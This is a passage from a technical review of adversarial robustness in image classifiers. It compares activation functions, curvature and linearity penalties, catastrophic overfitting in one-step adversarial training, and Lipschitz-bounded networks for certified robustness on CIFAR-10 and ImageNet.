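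Their results also show that the lowest curvature is not the best. They tried x/(1 + e^(−βx)), a version of SiLU with curvature β/2 that is a straight line at β = 0 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Final robust accuracy on the test images rose from 45.2% at β = 0.5 to 50.6% at β = 10. With early stopping, β = 10 beat ReLU by 0.33 points, but that lead is too small to be conclusive because it was measured under 20-step PGD, which can overestimate robustness. Gowal and colleagues found one network, trained with a different adversarial loss, that kept 71.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.6% under their stronger attacks.

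### Letting training choose the shape

In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) used activation functions whose curvature is learned during training. They first tested normally trained networks against weak attacks, since strong attacks would have defeated every network. Networks were more robust if their activation functions gave positive outputs for negative inputs or had high but finite curvature. The results were similar under PGD and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so gradient masking probably did not cause them.

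They combined both properties in an activation called PSSiLU:

f(x) = x(σ(αx) − β)/(1 − β),

where σ is the sigmoid. α sets how sharply the curve bends, and a positive β makes the output positive for large negative inputs. The whole network shares one α and one β, so the activation adds only two numbers to the millions that training already adjusts.

The next table shows their results under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. "Small" is an 18-layer network, and "large" is the 28-layer type that Gowal and colleagues used. The extra data were six million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10.

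| Activation | Small | Small, extra data | Large | Large, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58 | 53.67 | 45.98 | 59.27 |
| SiLU | 46.78 | 54.07 | 47.51 | 55.10 |
| SiLU with learned α | 45.45 | 55.20 | 47.03 | 60.37 |
| PSSiLU | 44.70 | 58.21 | 48.26 | 61.96 |

With the synthetic images, PSSiLU beat ReLU by 4.5 points in the small network and 2.7 in the large one. Without them, its lead was 2.3 points in the large network and almost nothing in the small one. Dai and colleagues found that learned activations fitted the training images better but needed more data for this to carry over to test images.

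Dai and colleagues added a penalty on PSSiLU's β to limit overfitting, but β ended up at zero. This left a SiLU with a learned α, yet it did 1.6 to 3 points better than the same activation trained directly with the synthetic images. They concluded that the extra parameter had helped the optimiser find better weights. As with the Softplus slope on ImageNet, the advantage came from the course of training rather than the activation's final shape.

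When training could adjust the curvature of SiLU or Softplus, it moved both towards the shape of ReLU. This agrees with Singla and colleagues' finding that β = 10 worked better than β = 1. In these CIFAR-10 experiments, both results favoured a shape close to a ReLU with a slightly rounded corner.

Ordinary SiLU is hard to rank because results conflict. With extra data, Dai and colleagues found it 4.2 points worse than ReLU in the large network, while Gowal and colleagues found it 1.1 points better in the same type of network. The two groups used different extra images and training schedules. Their ReLU networks also differed by almost five points when trained on CIFAR-10 alone (45.98% and 50.80%), a larger gap than most of those between activations. A comparison of activations therefore applies mainly to the training recipe used.

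### Results from 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 comparison, Dang and colleagues concluded that ReLU was usually the best choice, but its ranking against Softplus depended on the learning rate schedule. Under FGSM, ReLU beat Softplus by 18 points with a fixed learning rate, while Softplus beat ReLU by 8 points when the learning rate fell during training.

Dang and colleagues reported 38.85% accuracy under FGSM for SiLU with a fixed learning rate. Singla and colleagues measured 48.91% for a SiLU network of similar size and the same attack budget under 20-step PGD, normally a much stronger attack. Dang and colleagues also added large noise to the test images, with a standard deviation about three times the attacker's budget per pixel, so their ranking is weak evidence about the activations.

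Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, kept ReLU and added a module, A3, that rescales the values inside the network. The module divides a layer's channels into two groups. If s₁ is the total size of all the values and s₂ the total for the selected group, it computes

f = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁),

then multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. With s₁ = 100 and s₂ = 50, for example, f is 0.85, so the selected channels shrink to 15% of their size and the others to 85%. During training, the module also produces an amplified version of the same values, and an extra loss rewards the network when the shrunken version classifies adversarial examples better than the amplified one.

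On CIFAR-10, the module raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained 18-layer network from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. The gap between the two accuracies grew from about 5 points to 11, which suggests that the module partly masks gradients.

Switching off the module after training separates the effects of training from those of rescaling. Without the module, the same network had 51.56% accuracy under PGD and 46.72% under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under AutoAttack, 2.4 of the 3 points, therefore came from the way the network was trained. Rescaling added 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, and an adaptive attack on the module might remove that 0.6.

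### How large is the effect?

Gowal and colleagues changed one part of adversarial training at a time, so the gains can be compared fairly. The table shows the gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, over their standard 28-layer ReLU network. The last row instead shows the gain over the same network trained with one attack step.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
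| SiLU instead of ReLU | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| TRADES instead of the usual loss | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Averaging the weights over training | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 46 layers instead of 28, each twice as wide | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Ten attack steps in training instead of one | 17.3 | 16.6 |

The extra images themselves added 7.6 points. Adversarial training matters far more than any of these changes. In the k-winners-take-all experiments, it raised the robust accuracy of a ReLU network from 0% to 43.6%.

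The activation had a larger relative effect on ImageNet. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy by 9.3 points, while making the ReLU network three times as deep raised it by 6.4. But SiLU's advantage shrank in larger networks. In the largest ResNet-style network Xie and colleagues tried, it was 4.9 points, with robust accuracy of 46.3% for ReLU and 51.2% for SiLU.

Record-setting networks combine so many changes that it is hard to tell how much the activation function contributes to their robustness. Gowal and colleagues used SiLU in their best CIFAR-10 network, which set a record of 65.88% in 2020, but they also gave it 70 layers, extra data, TRADES and weight averaging. Dai and colleagues' PSSiLU network led its category on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021. Neither result shows which activations the leading models use in 2026.

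### What happens to the 2014 trade-off?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks that are easier to optimise are also easier to fool. Under adversarial training, the opposite is mostly true. Activation functions with smoother slopes made the ImageNet networks both easier to fit and harder to fool.

The success of SiLU is weak support for the 2014 prediction. SiLU is curved and ReLU is not, but their outputs never differ by more than 0.28. For large positive inputs, SiLU is almost exactly a straight line with a slope of 1, so small changes can still add up. Dai and colleagues did not expect any of their activations to resist strong attacks without adversarial training.

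The 2014 argument concerned ordinary training, in which the loss measures only how well a network classifies unaltered images. An easily optimised network can reach a low loss and still be fragile. Adversarial training includes the attack in the loss, so better optimisation can directly improve robustness. In these experiments, it made networks of nearly linear units more robust, but it did not produce the much more nonlinear networks hoped for in 2014.

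## Does making a network more linear weaken it?

If linearity causes adversarial examples, training a network to be more linear near its inputs should make it easier to fool. Since 2018, several groups have trained networks this way, and most of the networks became harder to fool. This contradicts the simplest reading of the 2014 claim. But most of the methods also made the loss rise more slowly, and how fast the loss rises matters more than whether it rises in a straight line.

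### Slope and curvature

Close to an image x, the loss after a perturbation δ is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient at x, and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the input. If no entry of δ is larger than ε in absolute value, the slope term g·δ can reach ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is the sum from the linear argument with the gradient in place of the weights. The last term is the effect of curvature and is zero for a linear function.

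In Singla and colleagues' example, upward curvature reduced the distance to the boundary from 0.5 to 0.37. Cutting the slope from 2 to 0.1 would increase that distance to 10 without curvature, but only to 0.68 with it.

### Penalising curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) began by measuring how adversarial training affects curvature. They trained an ordinary 18-layer CIFAR-10 network for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature of its loss around test images. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, its accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM and from 0.2% to 56.9% under 20-step PGD. FGSM, which assumes the loss is linear around each image, was now almost as effective as PGD, so the more robust network was also more linear.

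Lower curvature might have been only a side effect of adversarial training. To find out, they penalised it directly and used no adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds this term to the training loss:

λ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The unit vector z points in the FGSM direction, along which the loss tends to bend strongly. The penalty is zero if the gradient is the same at both points. The step h must not be tiny, or it would miss the kinks in a ReLU network.

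The CURE network kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. In a larger network, CURE kept 41.4% and adversarial training kept 45.8%. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the larger CURE network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and the gradient-free attack SPSA left it at 44.5%, so gradient masking cannot explain much of the gain. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that robustness requires less curvature, contrary to the 2014 explanation.

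### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, looked for the point within the budget where a straight-line prediction of the loss is most wrong. The size of that error is

γ = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|.

A perturbation δ within the budget can change the loss by at most |g·δ| + γ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and γ is the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. Local linearity regularisation penalises both terms, evaluating |g·δ| at the perturbation that gives γ. Like adversarial training, it has to search for a perturbation at every training step, but the search can be shorter.

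The table gives accuracy in per cent for 28-layer CIFAR-10 networks that Qin and colleagues trained with the same Softplus activation. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, took 200 steps towards each wrong class and started from 20 random points.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11 | 48.79 |
| TRADES | 87.40 | 49.48 |
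| CURE | 84.31 | 45.43 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 86.83 | 51.13 |

On ImageNet, against perturbations of up to 4/255, local linearity regularisation with a two-step search reached 47.0% robust accuracy after 7 hours of training, while adversarial training with 30 steps reached 39.7% after 36 hours. At 16/255, both methods reached about 6% robust accuracy, and the regularised network was much less accurate on unaltered images (51.2% compared with 64.1%).

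### When one-step training collapses

The opposite change, from a nearly linear loss to a sharply curved one, can happen by accident during adversarial training. Training with FGSM takes much less compute than training with PGD, but it sometimes fails suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such failure in an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

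They tracked local linearity with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, the alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

FGSM training uses only one perturbed copy of each image, determined by the gradient at that image. The network can therefore lower its training loss by bending the function so that this copy is easy to classify, even if the loss is high elsewhere within the budget. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a network trained with steps of 8/255. After the collapse, its accuracy under FGSM was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255.

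This can happen without any change to the units. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a ReLU network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified noise, so small random changes switched many of its units on. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Starting FGSM from a random point delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed this to its smaller perturbations, for which a linear approximation is more accurate. With early stopping, plain FGSM gave 36.4% robust accuracy with a full step of 8/255 and 45.4% with a step of 7/255, about the same as the 45.6% with random starts.

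The paper's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss equal to one minus the gradient alignment. The table shows percentage accuracy without early stopping. The PGD attack took 50 steps from each of ten starting points, with the same perturbation budget as in training.

| Training method | Unaltered, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Unaltered, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
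| FGSM, random start | 84.3 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |

Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign networks kept 44.5% and 20.6% accuracy. The penalty made FGSM training about three times slower. It is also unnecessary where training does not collapse, as on ImageNet with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The absence of collapse may be why Xie and colleagues could compare activations on ImageNet using one-step training.

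Teymourian and colleagues found a warning sign that takes less computation. They compare the gradient used to make an adversarial example with the gradient at that example, which training has to compute anyway. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Their method uses similar information to adjust the size of the attack step during training.

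Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to learning a hidden trigger, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drifting weights. All three explanations could be compatible with a sharply curved loss.

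### Separating slope from straightness

GradAlign prevents the collapse, but it did not significantly improve robustness when Andriushchenko and Flammarion used it without adversarial training. CURE and local linearity regularisation also make the loss more linear, and they did improve robustness without adversarial training. This is probably because GradAlign depends only on the directions of the gradients, while the other two penalties also depend on their size.

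The earlier linear classifier for MNIST shows how a penalty on nonlinearity can reduce slope. Under attack, its logit falls in a straight line, but its loss rises by about 4.8, far more than the 0.07 predicted from the slope at the original image. The error γ is therefore about 4.7, even though the classifier is linear. Training can reduce this error by shrinking the weights or raising the original logit, and both make the image harder to attack.

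Qin and colleagues proved a related result for networks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a small γ implies a small slope term, provided that the network is reasonably confident in the correct class and a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate. In practice, penalising γ alone gave 49.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding the slope term raised it to 51.1%. The gain was larger on ImageNet, from 41.3% to 47.0%.

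A fairer test of linearity needs a measure that does not change when the loss is multiplied by a constant. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) divided the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient. To reduce this ratio, they used a shifted Softplus with a learned sharpness, penalised that sharpness, and limited how much each layer could amplify its input. They also trained networks with a penalty on the gradient's size, both with and without the low-curvature design.

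The next table shows results for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100. Slope is the average length of the gradient, and the last column gives the percentage accuracy under PGD with a straight-line budget of 0.1. All five networks classified about 77% of unaltered images correctly.

| Network | Slope | Normalised curvature | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6 |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7 |
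| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1 |
| Low curvature and slope penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7 |

Cutting normalised curvature to about a quarter raised robust accuracy by only 2 points. The slope-penalty network had similar curvature to the low-curvature network but a smaller slope, and its robust accuracy was 21 points higher. A stronger targeted version of PGD produced the same pattern, with robust accuracy of 22.1% for the ordinary network, 23.7% for the low-curvature network and 50.3% for the slope-penalty network.

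Curvature mattered more as the budget grew. Adding the low-curvature design to the slope penalty gained 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05 and 4.6 points at 0.2. The expansion predicts this, because the slope term grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation and the curvature term with the square of that size. Even 0.2 is small compared with the distance of about 1.7 that a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows, so these results may understate the effect of curvature in the usual tests.

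A small slope at the image does not by itself make a network robust, as the classifier with its logits multiplied by 100 showed. In *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) therefore used both slope and curvature to estimate the worst perturbation, and penalised the rise in loss there. On CIFAR-10, their networks were more robust than those trained with CURE or a slope penalty alone, and nearly as robust as adversarially trained ones.

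*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a slope penalty on unaltered images alone can work nearly as well as adversarial training on ImageNet, with 52% robust accuracy compared with 56%. But this worked well only with smooth activations. With ReLU, the gradient can jump close to the image, so a small slope at the image is weaker evidence that the slope is small nearby.

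### Other ways of changing the curvature

*Curvature Tuning* (2025) reports better robustness after adjusting the curvature of a trained network's decision boundary with a single parameter and no further training. This is close to the ideal experiment, but changing the activations can also change the slope. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated boundary curvature from queries alone and found a statistical link with robustness across many classifiers, but this does not establish causation.

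Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature of the activation function and found that networks were most robust at intermediate curvature, when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Too little curvature limited what the networks could learn.

Some researchers have made the units themselves more linear. *Linearity Grafting* (2022) replaced the less important ReLUs in a network with linear functions, which raised certified robustness on CIFAR-10 by more than 30%. Robustness is easier to certify in a network with fewer nonlinear units, so part of this gain may come from better proofs rather than a more robust network. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) supports this reading, since it attributes the benefit to smaller approximation errors and tighter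 bounds on how fast the output can change near an input.

### What a defender of the 2014 claim can still say

The 2014 arithmetic still holds, since the penalties that greatly improved robustness reduced the slopes that let small changes add up. But a linear function can have slopes that are small compared with its distance from the boundary. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for black and white images had no adversarial examples. In contrast, after one-step training collapses, the network is sharply nonlinear and PGD can fool it on every image.

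A defender can reply that the networks in these experiments became robust only with adversarial training or an added penalty. Ordinary training does little to keep the slopes small, so it may still often produce steep, nearly linear functions.

"More nonlinear" can also describe the function as a whole. If a network's output is constant around each image and changes only between images, the network is linear near the images, with a slope of zero, but highly nonlinear overall. CURE and local linearity regularisation act only near the training images, so they may push networks towards such functions, which ordinary training does not favour.

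Not all curvature is harmful. A loss that bends downwards rises less than its slope predicts, which is how a saturating unit was supposed to help. But as with saturation, the loss has to stay low for every perturbation within the budget.

The claim that ordinary networks are fooled because they are nearly linear is harder to defend. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD found adversarial examples for more than a third of the images that FGSM, which relies on a linear approximation, missed. The low-curvature network of Srinivas and colleagues also counts against the claim, because it was more linear than the ordinary network and had slightly larger gradients, yet was no easier to fool.

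## Which units come with a guarantee?

Most of the evidence so far comes from attacks, and a failed attack never proves that a network is robust. A certificate is a proof of robustness, and masked gradients cannot distort it. Many of the networks with the best certified accuracy get their guarantee from a limit on slope, and nearly all of their units are piecewise linear.

### From a slope to a certificate

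The linear argument also gives the simplest certificate. The earlier MNIST classifier has 784 weights of size 0.05, so an attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε shifts its logit by at most 39.2ε. An image with a logit of 5 is therefore safe if ε is below 5/39.2, or about 0.128.

For a network with several outputs, suppose that no output moves by more than ε when no input number moves by more than ε. The network then has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the max norm. If its top two scores are 0.7 and 0.5, an attacker can at worst lower the first by ε and raise the second by ε. With ε = 0.09, that gives 0.61 and 0.59, so the prediction stands. The gap of 0.2 makes the prediction safe for any ε below 0.1. With a Lipschitz constant of L, the prediction is safe for any ε below

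(top score − second score) / 2L.

If the budget is a straight-line distance, √2 replaces the 2, because the limit applies to the combined movement of all the outputs, so no two can both move by the full amount.

A large gap does not guarantee a safe prediction without a limit on slope. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 56-layer network with a slope-limited one around the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but it vanished within a distance of about 0.07. The slope-limited network's prediction was provably safe up to 0.24. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not extend the guarantee, because it multiplies both the gap and L by 100.

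Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of their layers gives an upper bound on it. That bound is usually too large to give a useful guarantee, so researchers either build layers with a small, known Lipschitz constant or calculate tighter bounds for a particular network and image.

The reported figure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate at the stated budget. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

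### Units that use only the largest difference

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced both the weighted sum and the activation with a distance:

u(x) = max_i |x_i − w_i| + b.

De Alfaro's units use a similar distance, but their scale factors let the slope grow from layer to layer. If a unit has no scale factors, moving every input by at most ε changes the largest difference by at most ε, so the unit's Lipschitz constant is 1 however many inputs it has.

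This limit holds however many layers are stacked. If no input number moves by more than ε, no output of the first layer does either. Those outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the same argument applies to it and to every later layer.

Layers of units that measure straight-line distance do not stack in this way. If the input moves by ε, the distance each unit measures to its stored point also changes by at most ε. But in a layer of 5,120 such units, every output might change by ε at once, which would move the list of outputs by √5,120 times ε, or about 72 times as far as the input.

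The new networks were hard to train. As with de Alfaro's units, most entries of the gradient are zero, and ordinary training updated fewer than 1% of the parameters in an epoch. Zhang and colleagues therefore started with a softer distance,

(Σ |x_i − w_i|^p)^(1/p),

with p = 8. An input whose difference is 80% of the largest then gets a gradient 0.8⁷, or 21%, as large. They gradually raised p to 1,000, where that share is practically zero, and used the true maximum for the last epochs, since only the maximum carries the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the softer distance raised certified accuracy from 7.02% to 32.56%.

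They also had to limit batch normalisation to shifting each unit's output, because rescaling the output would change its slope. To make deep networks trainable, they set one weight of each unit to −10 at the start. The difference for that input, |x_j + 10|, is then by far the largest, so the unit initially outputs x_j plus a constant.

With these changes and a suitable penalty on large weights, the network classified 56.80% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 33.30%. Adding two ordinary layers on top raised certified accuracy to 35.42%, compared with 33.38% for the best earlier method. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, this combination reached 93.09% certified accuracy.

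Zhang, Jiang and colleagues then raised the CIFAR-10 figure for the distance units alone from 33.30% to 40.06% by improving the training (*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, 2021). The guarantee was the same in both versions, so much of the early shortfall came from training.

### What limited weighted sums cannot represent

Keeping ordinary units and limiting their weights is simpler, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that networks built this way must be fragile on some very simple tasks. In the max norm, a weighted sum has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1.

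One such task is the logical OR. Each image has d pixels, each either black (0) or white (1), and the classifier has to tell whether any pixel is white. Any two different images differ by 1 in at least one pixel, so a classifier could be safe for any budget below 0.5. A single infinity-distance unit with all its weights at zero achieves this when the classifier's threshold is 0.5. The unit outputs the value of the brightest pixel, which is 0 for the all-black image and 1 for every other image.

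The weights in each weighted sum are limited so that their sizes add up to at most 1. Turning pixel i white in an otherwise black image changes the sum by w_i, so over all d pixels the sizes of these changes also add up to at most 1. An activation whose slope never exceeds 1 cannot enlarge them, and the next layer takes another weighted sum with the same limit, so the total stays at or below 1 at any depth. At least one pixel therefore changes the output by no more than 1/d. So the certified budget is at most 1/(2d) for at least one image, which is about 0.0006 for 784 pixels.

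The proof does not depend on the shape of the activation, so replacing ReLU with a sigmoid or any other curve would not remove the limit. Replacing the weighted sum with an operation that can respond fully to a single input does remove it. The theorem applies only when every layer has its own bound, so it does not rule out certifying an ordinary ReLU network in another way.

The same paper introduced SortNet, which generalises the infinity-distance unit. A SortNet unit shifts its inputs, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights again add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives the infinity-distance unit.

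Sorting long lists slows training, so Zhang and colleagues fixed the weights at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. During training, they dropped each value at random with probability ρ and kept the largest that remained, which on average equals the weighted sum of the sorted values. For example, with ρ = 0.5 and values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.625.

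On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, SortNet had a certified accuracy of 40.39% and an accuracy of 41.50% under a 100-step PGD attack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, even if PGD's gradients were poor.

### Sorting activations and the loss of slope

For attack budgets measured in straight-line (Euclidean) distance, researchers have kept weighted sums and changed the activation. A layer of weighted sums has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in this norm if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector. Rotations and reflections preserve a vector's length, so they meet this condition.

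ReLU also meets the limit because its slope is at most 1, but its slope is 0 when it is switched off. The network's slope is then below the limit used in the certificate, so its scores lie closer together. The formula still divides the gap between scores by the full limit, which makes the guarantee smaller.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that a network with limited weight matrices and any activations that never decrease, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, must be linear if its slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere. In practice, their slope-limited ReLU networks kept most units switched on, which preserved the gradient but left the networks less able to represent nonlinear functions.

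Their replacement, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two is called MaxMin, and it turns 0.3 and 0.8 into 0.8 and 0.3, for example. Sorting only changes the order of the values, so the gradient keeps its length as it passes back through the layer.

The absolute value of x shows the difference between ReLU and MaxMin. Suppose the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, which together have the same length as x. Whether x is positive or negative, ReLU leaves |x|/√2 and 0, and adding them with weights of 1/√2 gives |x|/2. MaxMin gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and combining them with weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 gives |x|. Both pairs of weights have length 1, so both networks obey the limit, but the ReLU network has half the slope. With the same limit in the certificate, its certified distance would be half as large.

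The MaxMin activation did badly in the max norm. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, a MaxMin network classified 97.0% of unaltered images correctly but had a certified accuracy of 2.0%. According to the Boolean analysis, this may be because each layer compares values only in pairs. Finding the largest of 784 inputs therefore takes at least 11 layers, and earlier experiments had used at most four. In their 2021 paper on distance units, Zhang and colleagues blamed the difficulty of training with limited weights. Both problems may have contributed.

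ReLU can also regain its lost slope with a shortcut around the unit. Subtracting twice the ReLU output from the input gives

x − 2 max(0, x) = −|x|,

which has a slope of size 1 on both sides of zero. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that slope-limited ReLU networks with shortcuts can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Training may not find a function even if the network can represent it. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), which tests another piecewise-linear alternative to MaxMin, notes that slope-limited networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it.

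### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best recent Euclidean results are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its activation replaces some of a layer's values with their absolute values and leaves the rest unchanged. Combined with rotations, it can do everything MaxMin does, because the larger of a and b is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. Training keeps the weight matrices as rotations or reflections at every step, which made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

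In the max norm, many researchers still certify ordinary ReLU networks. The simplest method uses interval bounds, as in the KAN defence described earlier. More precise methods split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are on or off. Their worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size, so researchers train networks to be easy to certify.

The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ReLU figures are from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). For the 2/255 result, SortNet had a small ordinary network on top.

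| Budget | Units | Unaltered images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm, 2/255 | ReLU | 79.8 | 62.7 |
| Max norm, 2/255 | SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 |
| Max norm, 8/255 | ReLU | 52.0 | 35.3 |
| Max norm, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | 40.4 |
| Euclidean, 36/255 | Absolute value | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| Euclidean, 36/255 | Absolute value, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| Euclidean, 108/255 | Absolute value, with generated images | 92.7 | 55.8 |

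In the max norm, SortNet leads by about 5 points at 8/255, but ReLU leads by about 6 at 2/255. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) credits the state of the art in the max norm to training that combines adversarial examples with calculated bounds on the network's outputs. De Palma improved the certified training of ReLU networks by having them imitate an adversarially trained network, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a similar approach. The 62.7% at 2/255 may therefore no longer be the best result.

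The Euclidean figures look better partly because the budgets are much smaller. A distance of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by less than one brightness level out of 255. A max-norm attack with a budget of 8/255 can change every number by eight levels, moving the image about 12 times as far. The 2025 paper's own network, which uses Euclidean limits, had a certified accuracy of 70.6% at a distance of 36/255 but an accuracy of only 21.0% under a max-norm attack of that size.

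On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' largest network reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a distance of 36/255 and 22.4% at a distance of 1.

The best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, according to Brau and colleagues. They do not give the perturbation budget, but such records normally use 8/255 in the max norm. The best certified accuracy in the table at that budget is about 34 points lower.

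Loose proofs explain little of this gap, since SortNet's attacked and certified accuracies differ by only about one point. SortNet's main weakness is that it misclassifies 45% of unaltered images. It also had far less training data than the 74% network, which was trained on 300 million generated images. Generated images help certified networks too, and raised the certified accuracy of one of Hu and colleagues' networks from 73.2% to 79.2% with no change in its size.

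A certificate can also be wrong because of an error in its calculation. One common method estimates a weight matrix's largest stretch by approaching the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and too large a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe a faulty program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although some had adversarial examples within that distance. They also warn that the low-precision arithmetic used to train LipNeXt could affect its limit. Infinity-distance units avoid the estimation problem because their formula fixes the slope at 1.

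### The same kind of unit, with a limit

The infinity-distance unit is a kind of maxout unit, one of the types that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples in 2014. It outputs the largest |x_i − w_i|, and each |x_i − w_i| is the larger of x_i − w_i and w_i − x_i, so a unit with n inputs outputs the largest of 2n linear functions. Each function depends on a single input, with a slope of 1 or −1. In an ordinary maxout unit, each function can depend on every input, so many small changes can add up.

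Curved units can have the same limit. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, and Zhang and colleagues used tanh in the ordinary layers they placed on top of their distance units. In the max norm, the same Boolean barrier applies to smooth and kinked activations if they follow limited weighted sums. The certificate depends only on the largest possible slope and the gap between the scores, so making a unit more curved does not by itself enlarge the guarantee.

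## What does theory predict for other activation functions?

Theorists have proved that, for whole families of networks, nearly every input has a small change that flips the prediction. The first such theorems covered only ReLU networks, which seemed to fit the view that piecewise-linear units cause adversarial examples. Later theorems cover almost any continuous activation, provided the weights are random. In trained networks, the choice of activation can affect robustness, but most of the theory on trained networks concerns two-layer networks and idealised data.

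### Networks with random weights

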